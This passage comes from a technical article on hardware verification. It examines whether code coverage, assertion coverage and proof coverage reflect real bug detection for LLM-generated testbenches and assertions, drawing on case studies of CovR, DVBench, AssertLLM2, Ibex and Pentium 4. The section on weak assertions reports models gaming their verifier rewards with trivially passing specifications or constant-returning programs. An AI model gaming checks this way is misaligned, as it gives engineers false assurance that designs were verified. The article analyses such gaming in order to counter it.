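Coverage rose by 18.95 points on average (22.3, 24.2, 12.1 and 17.2), while the share of environments that detected every mutant rose by 1.19 points on average (+2.5, −1.2, +3.44 and 0). In total, 85 of 572 environments detected every mutant, up from 74. On the CVDP designs, no more than one environment in 83 did so with either stimulus.

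*CovR* calls the 1.19 points an improvement in "mutation detection score". This differs from the usual mutation score, because an environment that went from detecting two of ten mutants to detecting nine would not have changed the figure.

### A reference model that put bytes where bits belonged

An example from the paper's appendix shows how coverage can rise without any gain in detection. The RTL correctly implements a 16-bit register made of two bytes. Each byte has its own enable signal, so a write can update either byte, both or neither, and a disabled byte keeps its old value. A reset sets the whole register to zero.

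The reference model that PRO-V-R1 generated stores the register as a list of 16 slots, one for each bit. When the upper byte is enabled, the model puts the whole byte into each of slots 8 to 15, instead of one bit per slot. It handles the lower byte the same way in slots 0 to 7. To produce its output, it joins the 16 slots as if each held eight bits, then keeps the last 16 bits. Those come from slots 14 and 15, which both hold a copy of the upper byte.

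Suppose a test resets the register and then writes the hexadecimal value CD12:

| Bytes enabled | Correct register | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0000 | 0000 |
| Lower only | 0012 | 0000 |
| Upper only | CD00 | CDCD |
| Both | CD12 | CDCD |

PRO-V-R1's stimulus either held the register in reset or kept both bytes disabled. The register stayed at zero and the faulty model also gave zero, so the environment passed the bug-free design. The environment could not have detected a bug in the write logic, because the stimulus never wrote to the register. CovR's stimulus did, so coverage rose and the environment reported an error in the bug-free design.

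The second environment is no better at finding bugs than the first, despite its better stimulus. Because its expected value is wrong, it reports an error for nearly any write, whether or not the RTL is correct.

The researchers think pass rates on bug-free designs were lower because stronger stimulus exposed hidden faults in the reference models. This is useful because an engineer who investigates the mismatch will find and fix the mistake in the reference model, whereas the original environment would have kept passing with a broken checker and an untested register. But the benefit comes only after that investigation and repair, which an automated system meant to run without an engineer has to do by itself. *ConfiBench*, which *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* describes as a successor to CorrectBench, instead masks test scenarios according to its confidence in them.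 Masking should reduce false alarms, but a masked scenario can't catch a bug.

### How far the figures support this reading

According to the abstract, CovR revealed 4.46% more undetected failures. That figure is the average change in the pass rate on bug-free designs, with the sign reversed. Three of the four pass rates fell, but CorrectBench's rose by 6.0 points on the CVDP designs, so the figure isn't a count of exposed faults.

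Coverage rose because CorrectBench ran on 40 of the 83 designs with CovR's stimulus, compared with only eight with its own. The number of designs whose bug-free version it passed rose only from seven to 12. Among the environments that ran, the share that passed the bug-free design therefore fell from 88% to 30%, and it also fell in the other three comparisons. This fits the researchers' reading, although the 32 additional designs may also be harder to model.

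Some of the failures on correct designs may come from the way the researchers connected the systems. The version of CovR used in this experiment averaged 78.7% coverage on the CVDP designs when run by itself, but 55.4% inside PRO-V-R1, even though nearly all the environments ran. Coverage may have dropped because a file with one set of inputs per clock cycle can't reproduce inputs that change between clock edges. A timing mismatch could also make a sound reference model disagree with correct RTL. The paper analyzes the register example but doesn't sort the other failures by cause, so we don't know how many were due to faulty reference models.

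Part of CorrectBench's coverage gain comes from environments that used to fail and now run, because a failed simulation counts as zero coverage. This explains roughly half of the 22.3-point gain on the 203 easier designs and probably most of the 24.2-point gain on the CVDP designs. PRO-V-R1 already ran on about nine designs in ten, so its gains of 12.1 and 17.2 points come almost entirely from stimulus that exercises more of the design. CovR had an advantage in writing such stimulus because it reads the RTL and coverage reports, while the original systems work from the specification.

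### When a false alarm counts as a detection

The faulty register model would report an error on every mutant if the stimulus performed a write. If that counted as detection, a checker that rejected every design would get a perfect score.

CorrectBench rules this out because Qiu and colleagues apply the mutant test only to environments that have already passed the bug-free design. *CovR* cites the same method but doesn't repeat this condition in its definition. Its figures are consistent with the condition, since the share of environments that detects all ten mutants never exceeds the share that passes the bug-free design. The thresholds also differ, as CorrectBench requires agreement with a trusted testbench on 80% of the mutants, while CovR requires detection of all ten.

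If the condition applied, better stimulus can raise or lower the number of environments that detect every mutant. It can expose a mutant that earlier tests missed, which adds an environment to the count, or a fault in the reference model, which removes one. On the 203 easier designs, the number of CorrectBench environments that passed the bug-free design fell from 73 to 45, but the number that detected every mutant rose from 14 to 19. For PRO-V-R1, the first number fell from 106 to 98 and the second rose from 58 to 65. The new stimulus therefore found more planted bugs where the reference model was good enough to detect them.

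Earlier results also suggest that weak stimulus was a problem. On RTLLM, GPT-4o's testbenches passed 42% of the bug-free designs but matched a trusted testbench on every mutant for only 6% of them. Zhao, Wu and colleagues attribute such drops to short, repetitive stimulus that rarely triggers a mutant.

### A measure that misses partial progress

Requiring all ten detections is strict. If an environment has an independent 80% chance of detecting each mutant, it detects all ten only 11% of the time. At 50% per mutant, it does so about once in a thousand attempts. Improving from 50% to 80% would be very useful to an engineer, but it would add only 11 points to this measure. PRO-V-R1 reports that on RTLLM, 18% of its environments gave the right verdict on at least eight mutants in ten, but only 6% did so on all of them.

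Another problem is that some mutants may behave exactly like the original design. *GateTruth* (2026), an audit of hardware benchmarks, notes that no testbench can detect such a mutant, so even one among the ten would make a perfect result impossible. *CovR* doesn't mention removing them.

The flat result on the CVDP designs is therefore weaker evidence against coverage than it looks. Among the PRO-V-R1 environments that ran, CovR raised average coverage from about 43% of the target to about 60%. If the mutants were spread evenly and a testbench with perfect checkers could detect only those in the logic it exercised, its chance of detecting all ten would have risen from about 0.02% to 0.6%. With a rise that small, we would expect to see no change across 83 designs. Real designs are more varied than this, but the calculation shows that the measure was very unlikely to detect the improvement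 in coverage.

Faulty reference models don't explain everything either. Of the 83 designs, PRO-V-R1 with CovR's stimulus ran on 77 and passed the bug-free version of 30, but it detected all ten mutants of just one. A wrong reference model could directly explain only the 47 failures on correct hardware. Another 29 environments passed the correct hardware but missed at least one mutant. Some of these may have had reference models with faults that even the new stimulus didn't reach, and others may have had good models but too little stimulus.

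The experiment would be easier to interpret if the researchers had reported the average share of mutants detected and had repeated the experiment with a correct reference model in place of the generated one. The repeat would show how many mutants CovR's stimulus makes it possible to detect and how many of those the checker misses. In these two systems, large gains in coverage brought few complete successes, and the register example shows one way that happens.

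### Stimulus and checkers in CVDP

CovR combined its stimulus with reference models written by small language models, with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Larger models might write better ones. The original CorrectBench, using GPT-4o, passed 79.5% of its 156 bug-free designs, while the small model in the CovR experiment passed 36.0% of a somewhat different set. Even with GPT-4o, about 32 designs failed at this step, more than the 15 that then failed at the mutants. CorrectBench's final pass rate was 54.9% on designs that store values from earlier cycles and 84.2% on those that don't. A reference model for a design with memory has to get every update right and in the right cycle.

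CVDP's separate stimulus and checker tasks allow a more direct comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gap between the two was the widest among the eight model configurations that Pinckney and colleagues tested in 2025. They also tested the models on a smaller set of more complex problems designed for agents, with 18 stimulus and 18 checker problems, again allowing one attempt and no tools.

| Model | Stimulus | Checkers | Stimulus, agent problems | Checkers, agent problems |
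|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 6% | 7% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21% | 5% | 8% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16% | 10% | 4% | 13% |
| o4-mini | 13% | 11% | 6% | 7% |

On the main set, all eight models did better at stimulus than at checkers. o4-mini scored highest on checkers, at 11%, but a different model scored highest on stimulus. On the agent problems, this gap disappeared or reversed for several models. The two tasks have different pass conditions, so the percentages don't show directly which task is harder. Many of the failures were more basic, since the models often couldn't write syntactically valid testbench code.

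Stimulus scores have improved greatly since then. The best CHORUS model passed 88.0% of its trials, although it had the RTL and could revise its drafts. There is no comparable update to the checker scores from 2025. One practical obstacle is that CVDP requires a commercial simulator to score stimulus, checkers and assertions. *ChipCraftBrain* (2026), which evaluates a system for writing RTL, leaves out all 187 of those problems, citing this requirement. Researchers have still trained models on stimulus despite the cost of a simulator.

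### Frontier agents on complete environments

In *DVBench*, Qian, Li and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 95 verification tasks. For each task, the agent had to build a complete verification environment from a specification and a simulator, without seeing the RTL. To succeed, the environment had to accept the bug-free design, detect ten mutants, reach 90% on each of four code coverage measures, and contain a reference model that exactly matched the correct design on separate tests. Experts reviewed the mutants and kept only those that legal inputs could expose.

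The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on 20 of the 95 tasks. It passed 90 of the bug-free designs, so this was much less of an obstacle than in the experiments with small models. It met all four coverage thresholds on 35 tasks but still missed at least one mutant on ten of those.

Coverage was still informative about bug detection. The agent detected every mutant on 25 of the 35 tasks that met the coverage thresholds (71%) and on 28 of the 60 that didn't (47%). Easier designs probably explain part of this difference, since they make both goals easier to reach. The agents also received no coverage scores while they worked, so they couldn't optimize for them, which may have kept coverage more informative. But more than half of the environments that detected every mutant missed a threshold, so a team that required the thresholds would have rejected them.

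Of the 90 environments that passed the bug-free design, 26 still had a faulty reference model, which gave wrong answers on the separate tests. Qian and colleagues point out that an agent writes its stimulus and reference model together, so both can contain the same oversimplification. An agent that overlooks a situation in the specification is unlikely to model it correctly or test it. PRO-V-R1's register also had a faulty model and tests that never reached the fault.

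For a strong agent, though, the most common problem was insufficient testing rather than the reference model. Qian and colleagues examined 50 of Astra's unsuccessful attempts from an earlier version of the evaluation and attributed 35 to insufficient testing, 13 to the reference model and two to simulation limits.

More code coverage would not necessarily have fixed the 35. In one task, a network filter had to accept packets whose type field was 0800 in hexadecimal. The agent tried several wrong types but never one that differed from 0800 only in the last bit, so it missed a mutant that ignored that bit. In another, a buffer was supposed to capture data only at the clock edge. The agent always kept its data steady after the edge, so it couldn't tell the correct design from a mutant that kept accepting changes while the clock was high. As with the saturating adder, these tests ran the relevant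 logic, but without the inputs that would have exposed the mutants.

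## Generated assertions that pass without checking much

A reference model has to predict every output, and the generated ones often got some wrong. An assertion states a single rule, so it is easier to write and for an engineer to review. A language model can produce hundreds of assertions for one design. A team can count how many a formal tool proved or the tests triggered, but either count can be high even if the assertions check very little.

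### A handshake and four outcomes

A SystemVerilog assertion usually has a trigger and a required consequence. The one below applies to a handshake, in which one block raises *req* to make a request and another raises *ack* to acknowledge it:

```systemverilog
assert property (@(posedge clk) req |-> ##[1:4] ack);
```

The simulator evaluates this rule at every rising clock edge. If *req* is 1, the rule is triggered, and *ack* must be 1 at one of the next four edges. If *req* is 0, the rule requires nothing. The last row of the table uses a looser rule, `req |-> s_eventually ack`, which sets no deadline for *ack*.

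| What happens in the simulation | Outcome | Does assertion coverage count it? |
|---|---|---|
| *req* stays at 0 | Never triggered | No |
| *req* in cycle 10, *ack* in cycle 12 | Triggered and passed | Yes |
| *req* in cycle 10, no *ack* by cycle 14 | Triggered and failed | Yes |
| *req* in cycle 10, no deadline, no *ack* before the run ends in cycle 1,000 | Triggered, but no finite run could have refuted it | Yes |

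No finite simulation can show that a design breaks the looser rule, because the acknowledgement might still come in cycle 1,001. Some simulators list these unfinished attempts at the end of a run, but don't count them as violations. A block that ignores every request could therefore reach full assertion coverage without a failure, and an engineer would notice only if the tool also counted how often *ack* followed. A formal tool can show that the design breaks the rule by finding a loop in which it returns to an earlier state without acknowledging the request.

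Even the rule with a deadline can miss dropped requests. If *req* is 1 in cycles 1, 2 and 3 and *ack* is 1 only in cycle 4, that one acknowledgement satisfies the rule for all three requests, so a design that drops two of every three requests could pass.

### Vacuous proofs

Even when a formal tool considers every legal input, an assertion's trigger may never occur. An engineer may have told the tool to assume inputs that rule out requests, or the assertion may name the wrong signal. *Coverage Metrics for Formal Verification*, by Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi, gives the example "every request is eventually granted", which holds vacuously in a design that never sends a request.

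Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh gave a general definition of vacuity in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas*. A formula holds vacuously if it is true of the design and has a part that could be replaced with anything without making the formula false. Kupferman and Vardi later showed that if the part occurs only once, trying "true" and "false" as replacements is enough.

For the handshake, replacing *ack* with a constant 0 gives a rule that any request would violate. If the tool still proves it, there are no requests. Replacing *req* with a constant 1 gives a rule that *ack* must arrive within four cycles of any point in time, whether or not there was a request. If the tool proves this, the acknowledgements don't depend on requests, perhaps because a designer has tied *ack* to 1.

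Checking only whether the trigger can occur would miss the tied *ack*, since requests do happen. *Verify the Verifier* (Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues, 2026) uses this narrower check to decide whether a proof is vacuous. But the broader definition flags harmless cases too, such as a memory that is always ready and so may correctly hold *ack* at 1. *Vacuity in practice* (Ben-David, Copty and colleagues) notes that engineers don't regard every vacuity found in real projects as a problem.

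### Would a change to the design break the proof?

Vacuity concerns one property at a time. A team also needs to know whether its properties, taken together, leave parts of the design unchecked. It can't directly reuse simulation coverage for this, because a formal tool visits every reachable part of the design and would always report 100%.

Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi, in *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking*, ask whether a part of the design matters to the proof. They flip the value of a signal in one state and check the property again. If the property now fails, it covers that signal in that state. They also propose a variant that fixes a signal at 0 or 1 throughout the circuit. They exclude inputs, since the design doesn't control them.

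Their later paper adds vacuity coverage, which counts part of a design as covered if changing it leaves the property true but vacuous. In its example, every grant to a first user must lead to a grant to a second user. Removing the second user's final grant breaks the property. Removing the first user's grant leaves the property true only because nothing triggers it, so that grant also counts as covered. In another state, the design gives the second user an extra grant, and removing it doesn't break the property or make it vacuous. The property neither requires nor forbids this extra grant, which may mean that the specification is incomplete.

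Checking every change separately takes many proofs. To reduce this work, *Proof based coverage metrics for formal verification* proposes running the proof once and counting the design elements it needed. Formal tools now report two related measures. Cone-of-influence coverage counts all the logic connected, directly or indirectly, to the signals in an assertion. Proof coverage, which Eslinger and colleagues compared with simulation coverage, counts only the logic that the proof used.

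Even with full proof coverage, an assertion can hold when the covered logic has a bug. For example, a proof that *ack* arrives within four cycles may depend on the counter that sets the delay. If a bug changes the delay from two cycles to three, the assertion still holds.

### Coverage and detected bugs on 83 designs

In *AssertLLM2*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of coverage and the detection of planted bugs. They collected 83 open-source designs, from serial ports to processors, and gave six language models a cleaned-up specification of each, without the RTL. Each model wrote three sets of assertions per design.

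The researchers kept the assertions that a formal tool proved on the correct design. They then ran these on 20 faulty versions of the design, each with one planted bug. An equivalence checker had already removed any version that behaved exactly like the original. A bug counted as detected if at least one assertion failed.

| Model | Cone-of-influence coverage | Proof coverage | Bugs detected | Bugs detected, three runs merged |
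|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.7% | 23.3% | 11.7% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.7% | 22.5% | 10.2% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.5% | 20.2% | 9.8% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.7% | 16.8% | 9.2% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 54.9% | 12.8% | 6.8% | 12.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 37.3% | 9.1% | 5.1% | 8.0% |

The two measures of how much the assertions check gave very different results. Claude's assertions were connected to about two thirds of the logic but caught only about two bugs in 20. This was after the researchers had used the correct design to discard the 45% of Claude's valid assertions that the tool couldn't prove, which a project team can't do because it has no correct design to use.

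Proof coverage does, however, rank the six models in exactly the same order as single-run bug detection, and the correlation between the two is 0.98. This resembles the Java study, where coverage tracked bug detection across models but hardly at all within one model. Here too, the agreement is weaker for individual designs. On a small cipher called PRESENT, both kinds of coverage were nearly complete, yet the assertions caught only a moderate share of the bugs. On xgate, a coprocessor, they caught some bugs despite low proof coverage.

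Merging the three runs raised Gemini's cone-of-influence coverage only from 62.5% to 66.9%, but nearly doubled the share of bugs it detected. The additional assertions mostly concerned logic that earlier ones had already reached, but they caught different bugs. Proof coverage rose more, from 20.2% to 27.1%, but after merging, Gemini ranked third of the six on proof coverage and first on bugs detected.

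It is unclear how high the detection rates should be. Wu and colleagues don't compare them with rates for assertions written by engineers, and a planted bug may change a detail that the specification doesn't settle. All six models date from 2025. *AssertGen* (2025), which also reports coverage and planted bugs, argues that assertions needn't detect most of those bugs because engineers write assertions to protect specific important properties. That argument is fair for a few assertions added to a testbench with a good reference model, but weak for a large generated set whose coverage a team wants to use as evidence that it has checked the design.

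*AssertGen*'s results show how weak such sets can be. On a controller for I2C, a simple serial bus, its assertions detected 31.14% of the mutants, while two earlier generators each detected under 2%. *DeepAssert* (2025) examined the assertions that one of those generators, AssertLLM, wrote for I2C when asked for deeper checks, and found that most only checked a signal's bit width. An assertion that an 8-bit port has eight bits can hardly fail, because a bug in the controller's behaviour doesn't change its port widths.

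### Restating the design

A generator with access to the RTL can write passing assertions more easily by turning each assignment in the code into an assertion that the assignment holds. The tool will prove all of them, because they describe what the design does. If they have no trigger condition, they apply in every cycle, so assertion coverage is also complete. A generator rewarded for the number of proven or triggered assertions could earn its reward this way without using the specification.

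Mali and Karfa (2026), in *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation*, tried generating assertions from faulty RTL. Their design is a 4-bit adder made of four one-bit stages, each of which passes a carry to the next. A stage should produce a carry when at least two of its three inputs are 1. The designer has written an "and" in place of an "or":

```systemverilog
cout = (a & b) | ((b & cin) & (a & cin));  // faulty
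cout = (a & b) | (b & cin) | (a & cin);    // correct
```

The faulty line simplifies to *a & b*, so the stage's carry-out does not depend on the incoming carry. The adder then computes 3 + 1 as 0. A language model wrote 14 assertions from this faulty RTL, and a formal tool could prove only five on the correct adder. Some of the other nine may have been wrong for unrelated reasons, and this is one small design. But an assertion that *cout* equals *a & b* would pass on the faulty adder for every input and fail on the correct one.

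Wu and colleagues found signs of the same problem on larger designs. In a second experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the specification together with RTL containing five bugs. This helped the model aim its assertions at the faults on PRESENT and a Fourier transform circuit, but detection fell substantially on xgate and the openMSP430 processor. The researchers suggest that the buggy RTL misled the model into following the faulty behaviour instead of the specification.

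Rewarding proven assertions can also favour vague requirements. Mali and Karfa had a model write two deliberately vaguer versions of the adder's specification, then generate assertions from each. The tool proved all 15 assertions from one version and all eight from the other, but formal coverage was only 15.91% and 7.50%, respectively.

They also counted vacuous assertions from two published generators, SANGAM and AssertionForge, on two designs, and found 244 out of 905 (27%). One cause was that the models used signal names from the specification that don't exist in the RTL. One assertion for the adder applies only when a nonexistent signal, *tmp*, is 1, and it then requires the lowest bit of the sum to be wrong. If the tool treats *tmp* as always 0, this assertion passes.

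Mali and Karfa attribute the high coverage of these sets mainly to the vacuous assertions, but they give no coverage figures with those assertions removed. SANGAM revises its assertions using feedback from a proof tool, and AssertionForge doesn't. SANGAM had the larger vacuous share on one design and the smaller on the other, so Mali and Karfa's counts don't show that such feedback makes vacuity worse. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* warns that a search like SANGAM's can favour weak or vacuous assertions if it optimizes mainly for success in the formal tool.

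The clearest documented cases of a trained model doing this come from software. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, which proves that a program meets its stated preconditions and postconditions. *Re:Form* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write such specifications and rewarded it when the verifier accepted them. The model learned to write weak specifications that passed trivially. *Re:Form* then added a reward based on logical containment, which can distinguish a stronger specification from a weaker one.

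In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the model wrote programs to meet given specifications. Some specifications were so weak that a program returning a constant satisfied them, and the model earned the full reward without writing the intended algorithm.

### Filters against weak assertions

The simplest filter is to withhold reward for trivial statements. *SpecRL* (2026), another reinforcement learning system for software specifications, gives no reward for the postcondition "true", which every program satisfies, or the precondition "false", which no call can meet. Without this rule, a trivial specification that passes verification can score higher than a meaningful one that fails, and the model may learn to write trivial ones.

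Planting bugs in the design exposes a wider range of weak assertions. *AssertCoder* (2025) deletes any assertion that detects none of the planted bugs, then gives the model details of the bugs that every assertion missed. In *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026) plant 20 bugs per round and ask the model for stronger assertions if the current ones detect fewer than 85% of the valid bugs. On six of seven designs, the assertions detected between 90% and 100% of them.

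The seventh, a memory controller, stayed at 36.8% after four rounds. The proofs cover only a limited number of cycles, and some of the planted timing changes had no visible effect within that limit, so the low score doesn't necessarily mean the assertions were weak.

A high score also doesn't rule out assertions that merely restate the RTL. Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave their model the RTL, and assertions copied from the RTL are very good at detecting changes to it. In Mali and Karfa's adder, a mutation that happened to correct the carry would violate the copied assertion and count as a detected bug. Planted bugs measure how sensitive assertions are to changes in the design, so a team also has to make sure that the required behaviour comes from a source other than the RTL.

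Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues build this separation into their system. One language model reads the specification and a record of signal values from passing tests, and reports anything that seems to contradict the specification. It has no access to the RTL. A second model turns each report into assertions. It gets an excerpt of the RTL with the comments removed, but may use it only for signal names, their connections and enabling conditions, and must take the required behaviour from the specification.

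The researchers tested the system on four blocks from OpenTitan, using the project's own testbenches. They planted 564 bugs and found 68 that changed a block's behaviour during the tests without causing any test to fail. The first model reported the effects of 55 of these, and the system produced a confirmed assertion for 41. A confirmed assertion failed on the faulty design and held on the original, and its trigger could occur in the original. Generated assertions can thus catch bugs that an established testbench misses, but confirming them this way required the original design. On a real project, an engineer would have to compare each failing assertion with the specification to decide whether the design or the assertion was wrong.

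## Processor bugs that the coverage model left out

A functional coverage model can leave out a situation, just as assertions can leave a requirement unchecked. The score is then the same whether or not the tests reached that situation. Code coverage often misses it too, because many bugs need several ordinary events to happen together, and separate tests may already have run the code for each event.

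### How quickly combinations grow

No coverage model can list every combination of events in a large design. Suppose ten features of a processor matter, such as the type of instruction, the privilege level and the memory delay, and each has four bins. Listed separately, they need 40 bins. Each of the 45 possible pairs of features has 16 combinations, so crossing all the pairs takes 720 bins. Crossing all ten features at once takes 4<sup>10</sup>, or 1,048,576 bins, and these describe only a single cycle. If a bug depends on what happens in two successive cycles, the full cross has about 1.1 trillion bins.

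Engineers therefore have to choose which features to cross. The choice matters less if the tests are random. A generator that picks each feature's bin at random fills all 720 pairwise bins after about 110 tests on average, and those tests also reach many combinations of three or more features that nobody listed. The table shows how likely 110 such tests are to miss a bug triggered only by one particular combination.

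| Features that must line up | Bins needed to list every such combination | Chance that 110 random tests miss the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 7,680 | 18% |
| 4 | 53,760 | 65% |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 99.99% |

A tool that targets the 720 bins directly can fill them with about 30 tests. Each test covers only one combination of values for any three features, so 30 tests cover at most 30 of the 64 possible combinations. The tests will therefore probably miss a bug that requires a specific combination of three features, even though pairwise coverage is complete.

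### A memory protection bug in Ibex

In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*, Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) used formal proofs to compare a processor's RTL with the official definition of its instruction set. They worked mainly on CHERIoT-Ibex, a Microsoft version of Ibex with extra memory protection. They also checked the original Ibex, which they call "production-ready", and found a bug in how it protects memory.

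Ibex's control and status registers hold its protection rules, which specify the regions of memory a program may read, write or execute. One kind of instruction overwrites such a register, another sets selected bits to 1, and a third clears selected bits to 0. By the time a rule changes, Ibex may already have fetched the next instruction and checked it against the old rule. It therefore has to flush its pipeline, discarding what it has fetched and starting again.

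Ibex didn't flush its pipeline after a clear instruction, which clears bits in a control register. If a program used one to remove its own permission to execute the region of memory it was running in, the next instruction should have caused an exception, but Ibex would have run it. Ploix and colleagues don't consider this a significant vulnerability, and they say it is unclear how often programs use clear instructions to change the registers that hold these permissions.

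lowRISC's *Ibex Regression Results* (2024), from the organisation that maintains Ibex, gives the coverage on 4 July 2024, the year before the paper appeared. Functional coverage was 94.0%, statement coverage 95.9%, branch coverage 90.6% and assertion coverage 98.1%. Of 870 runs of the tests aimed at memory protection, 863 passed. Coverage was therefore high but not complete. lowRISC describes verification at Ibex's stage, which requires over 90% code and functional coverage, as almost complete but not yet closed.

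Filling the remaining bins might not have exposed the bug. lowRISC's *Coverage Plan* states that register addresses "do not need to be crossed with the variety of CSR instructions" (CSR stands for control and status register), because all these instructions use the same interface to read and write the registers. That reasoning works for checking whether the right value reaches the register, but the decision to flush the pipeline also depended on the kind of instruction. Tests could fill all the plan's bins for register writes by overwriting each register, without ever using an instruction that clears bits.

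Adding the missing bins would have been easy. The RISC-V rules for 16 protected regions occupy 20 registers, and crossing those with the three kinds of instruction gives 60 bins. The same plan crosses seven features at once elsewhere. But the engineers had a plausible reason to think that the distinction didn't matter.

They foresaw the general danger, since the plan includes memory accesses close to a change in the rule that allows or forbids them. Unlike most items in the plan, this one has no named bin, and a test that overwrote the register without using a clear instruction would have satisfied it anyway. The published plan is undated, so its wording may have been different when the bug was found. Ibex also takes some bins from RISCV-DV, a separate random program generator. These might count clear instructions, but to cover this bug they would have to record a clear of a protection register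 followed by an instruction that the change affects.

### Bugs in CHERIoT-Ibex that needed several events

Ploix and colleagues found around 30 bugs in the CHERIoT-Ibex processor, nearly all in the memory protection it adds. This protection uses capabilities, which are pointers that also carry the limits of the memory they may access and the operations they permit. The design was still at an early stage, and Ploix and colleagues give no coverage figure for it. They expect intensive simulation would have found some of the bugs. The bugs therefore didn't escape closed coverage, but the conditions that trigger them show how specific a coverage bin may need to be.

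One bug involved an instruction that loads a capability from memory and is illegal when a certain bit is set. In that case, the processor correctly raised an exception but still sent the load request. If memory replied in the same cycle that another instruction was finishing, the processor combined the two results with a bitwise OR. This changed the stored capability's address without the usual check, so the limits of the memory it could access might have moved. A test suite could cover illegal loads, slow memory replies and every instruction that might finish in that cycle without ever testing the three together.

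Another bug resembles the one in the saturating adder. To check a memory access, the processor subtracted the access width from the upper limit of the permitted region. With an upper limit of 0 and a width of 4 bytes, the subtraction wrapped around to 2<sup>32</sup> − 4, and the processor allowed accesses outside the region. Separate bins for a limit of 0 and a width of 4 would each cover only one of these two conditions.

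The proofs didn't require anyone to list these situations, because a formal tool checks every input that its assumptions allow. But Ploix and colleagues assumed that the processor never enters debug mode and that memory never reports a bus error, so their proofs don't cover those cases. They also didn't complete proofs for multiplication and division, and they left out an optional set of bit-manipulation instructions, in which another group found a bug.

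### What the CV32E40P record shows

CV32E40P is a RISC-V processor from the OpenHW Group, a non-profit that develops open-source hardware. The group froze version 1 in December 2020, after which any change to the verified configuration's behaviour required a new version number. According to OpenHW Group's *Verification*, engineers working on the next version found 30 issues by formal verification and 20 by simulation. These counts alone do not show how many bugs the original sign-off had missed.

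All 30 issues from formal verification concern floating-point or custom instructions, which were switched off in the frozen configuration, and 12 of the issues were errors in the manual. Under OpenHW Group's *Core Versions and RTL Freeze Rules*, a bug fix in that configuration would have changed an identification number that software can read. The number is still 0, which suggests that nobody found a bug there that needed fixing. The later proofs also covered the standard instructions, although with the custom instructions switched on. This counts in favour of the original verification.

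Coverage was only one part of that work. The project resolved 47 RTL issues before the freeze. Simulation found 18 of them, while formal verification and people reading the code found 13 each. The group attributes only two to constrained-random tests. Reading code doesn't show up in a coverage report, so a team that replaced it with more simulation could raise its coverage score and find fewer bugs.

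In the second version, some of the hardest bugs involved floating-point division. A division takes many cycles, so the processor runs it in the background and continues with other instructions. When the division wrote its result, it could corrupt an unrelated instruction in progress, such as a load whose data crossed a memory boundary. Formal verification found eight bugs of this kind involving slow floating-point instructions. Simulation found five related ones, and fixing one of these bugs created a deadlock.

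The instruction bins would not have singled out these situations. *Planning for RISC-V Success*, by Gouedo, Aubert and colleagues, describes how a conventional program, not a language model, generated the bins from a machine-readable definition of the instruction set. This saved the engineers from writing about 3,600 lines of code for 120 standard instructions and 9,000 for 300 custom ones. The bins in its example record which register an instruction used, whether its value was positive or negative, and which of its bits had been 0 and 1. Tests could fill every such bin without a division ever finishing during a misaligned load. The paper treats corner cases in a particular implementation as a separate kind of coverage, just as important but much harder to reuse.

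Their example also has a small gap in the bins for *cv.start*, an instruction that sets the start address of a hardware loop, which repeats code without branch instructions. The basic set has one bin for values of 1 or more and another for −1 or less, but none for 0. The extended set adds one. Simulation revealed a bug that occurred when software set a loop's counter to 0. If the generator used the same pattern for the instruction that sets the counter, the basic set wouldn't have required testing the value that triggered the bug.

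*Summary table update with final numbers and information* (Gouedo, 2025) reports the second version's coverage when it was frozen in 2024. For the configuration with custom instructions and no floating-point unit, the tests covered 99.8% of statements, 99.6% of branches and 99.2% of conditions. The groups for debugging, interrupts and the memory interface reached 100%, and the generated instruction bins reached 95.08%. The team had already fixed the bugs by then, so these figures don't show how high coverage was when the bugs were found. Holes in the code coverage led to two of the fixes by revealing default cases in the RTL that were missing or unreachable.

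Pascal (2025), an engineer on the project, also used coverage to question a possible bug. In *Adding CV32E40Pv2 Design issues list*, he asked for help with an open issue about the prefetch controller, which fetches instructions in advance. Because the tests had fully covered this module without waivers, he suggested, as a question, that the issue was either an invisible performance problem or not valid. He may have been right, but full coverage isn't enough to dismiss a reported bug, as the nine vectors for the adder showed.

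### A rounding bug in the Pentium 4

Some bugs depend on such specific data that no reasonable list of coverage conditions would include them. Bob Bentley of Intel described two in *Validating the Intel Pentium 4 Microprocessor* (2001). By tape-out, his team was tracking almost 2.5 million conditions within the processor's units and more than 250,000 between units. Its tests had reached almost 90% of the conditions within units and 75% of those between units.

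Formal verification found that the floating-point multiplier could produce a wrong result when rounding up. Multiplying two 68-bit numbers gives a product about twice as long, and the hardware has to drop the lower part. It first records in a "sticky bit" whether the dropped part contained any 1s, because this affects the rounding. The sticky bit could be wrong under the following conditions, counting bit positions from 0 on the right:

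- The lowest 1 in one number is at position *i*, and the lowest 1 in the other is at position *j*.
- The 14 bits directly above each of those 1s are all 0.
- *i* + *j* = 54.

The lower part of the product then contains a single 1, at position 54. Two uniformly random 68-bit numbers would meet these conditions less than once in 10<sup>23</sup> attempts. Numbers in real programs often end in many zeros, so the bug would have been less rare in practice.

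The other bug was in the floating-point adder, which signalled a carry that hadn't occurred when it received a specific combination of inputs. Bentley doesn't report whether any tracked condition described either bug. To write one for the multiplier bug, an engineer would have had to suspect one particular bit of the product. Bentley thought that either bug could have escaped both simulation and tests on finished chips, and might have led to a recall like the one over the original Pentium's division bug in 1994.

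### Missing bins at Samsung

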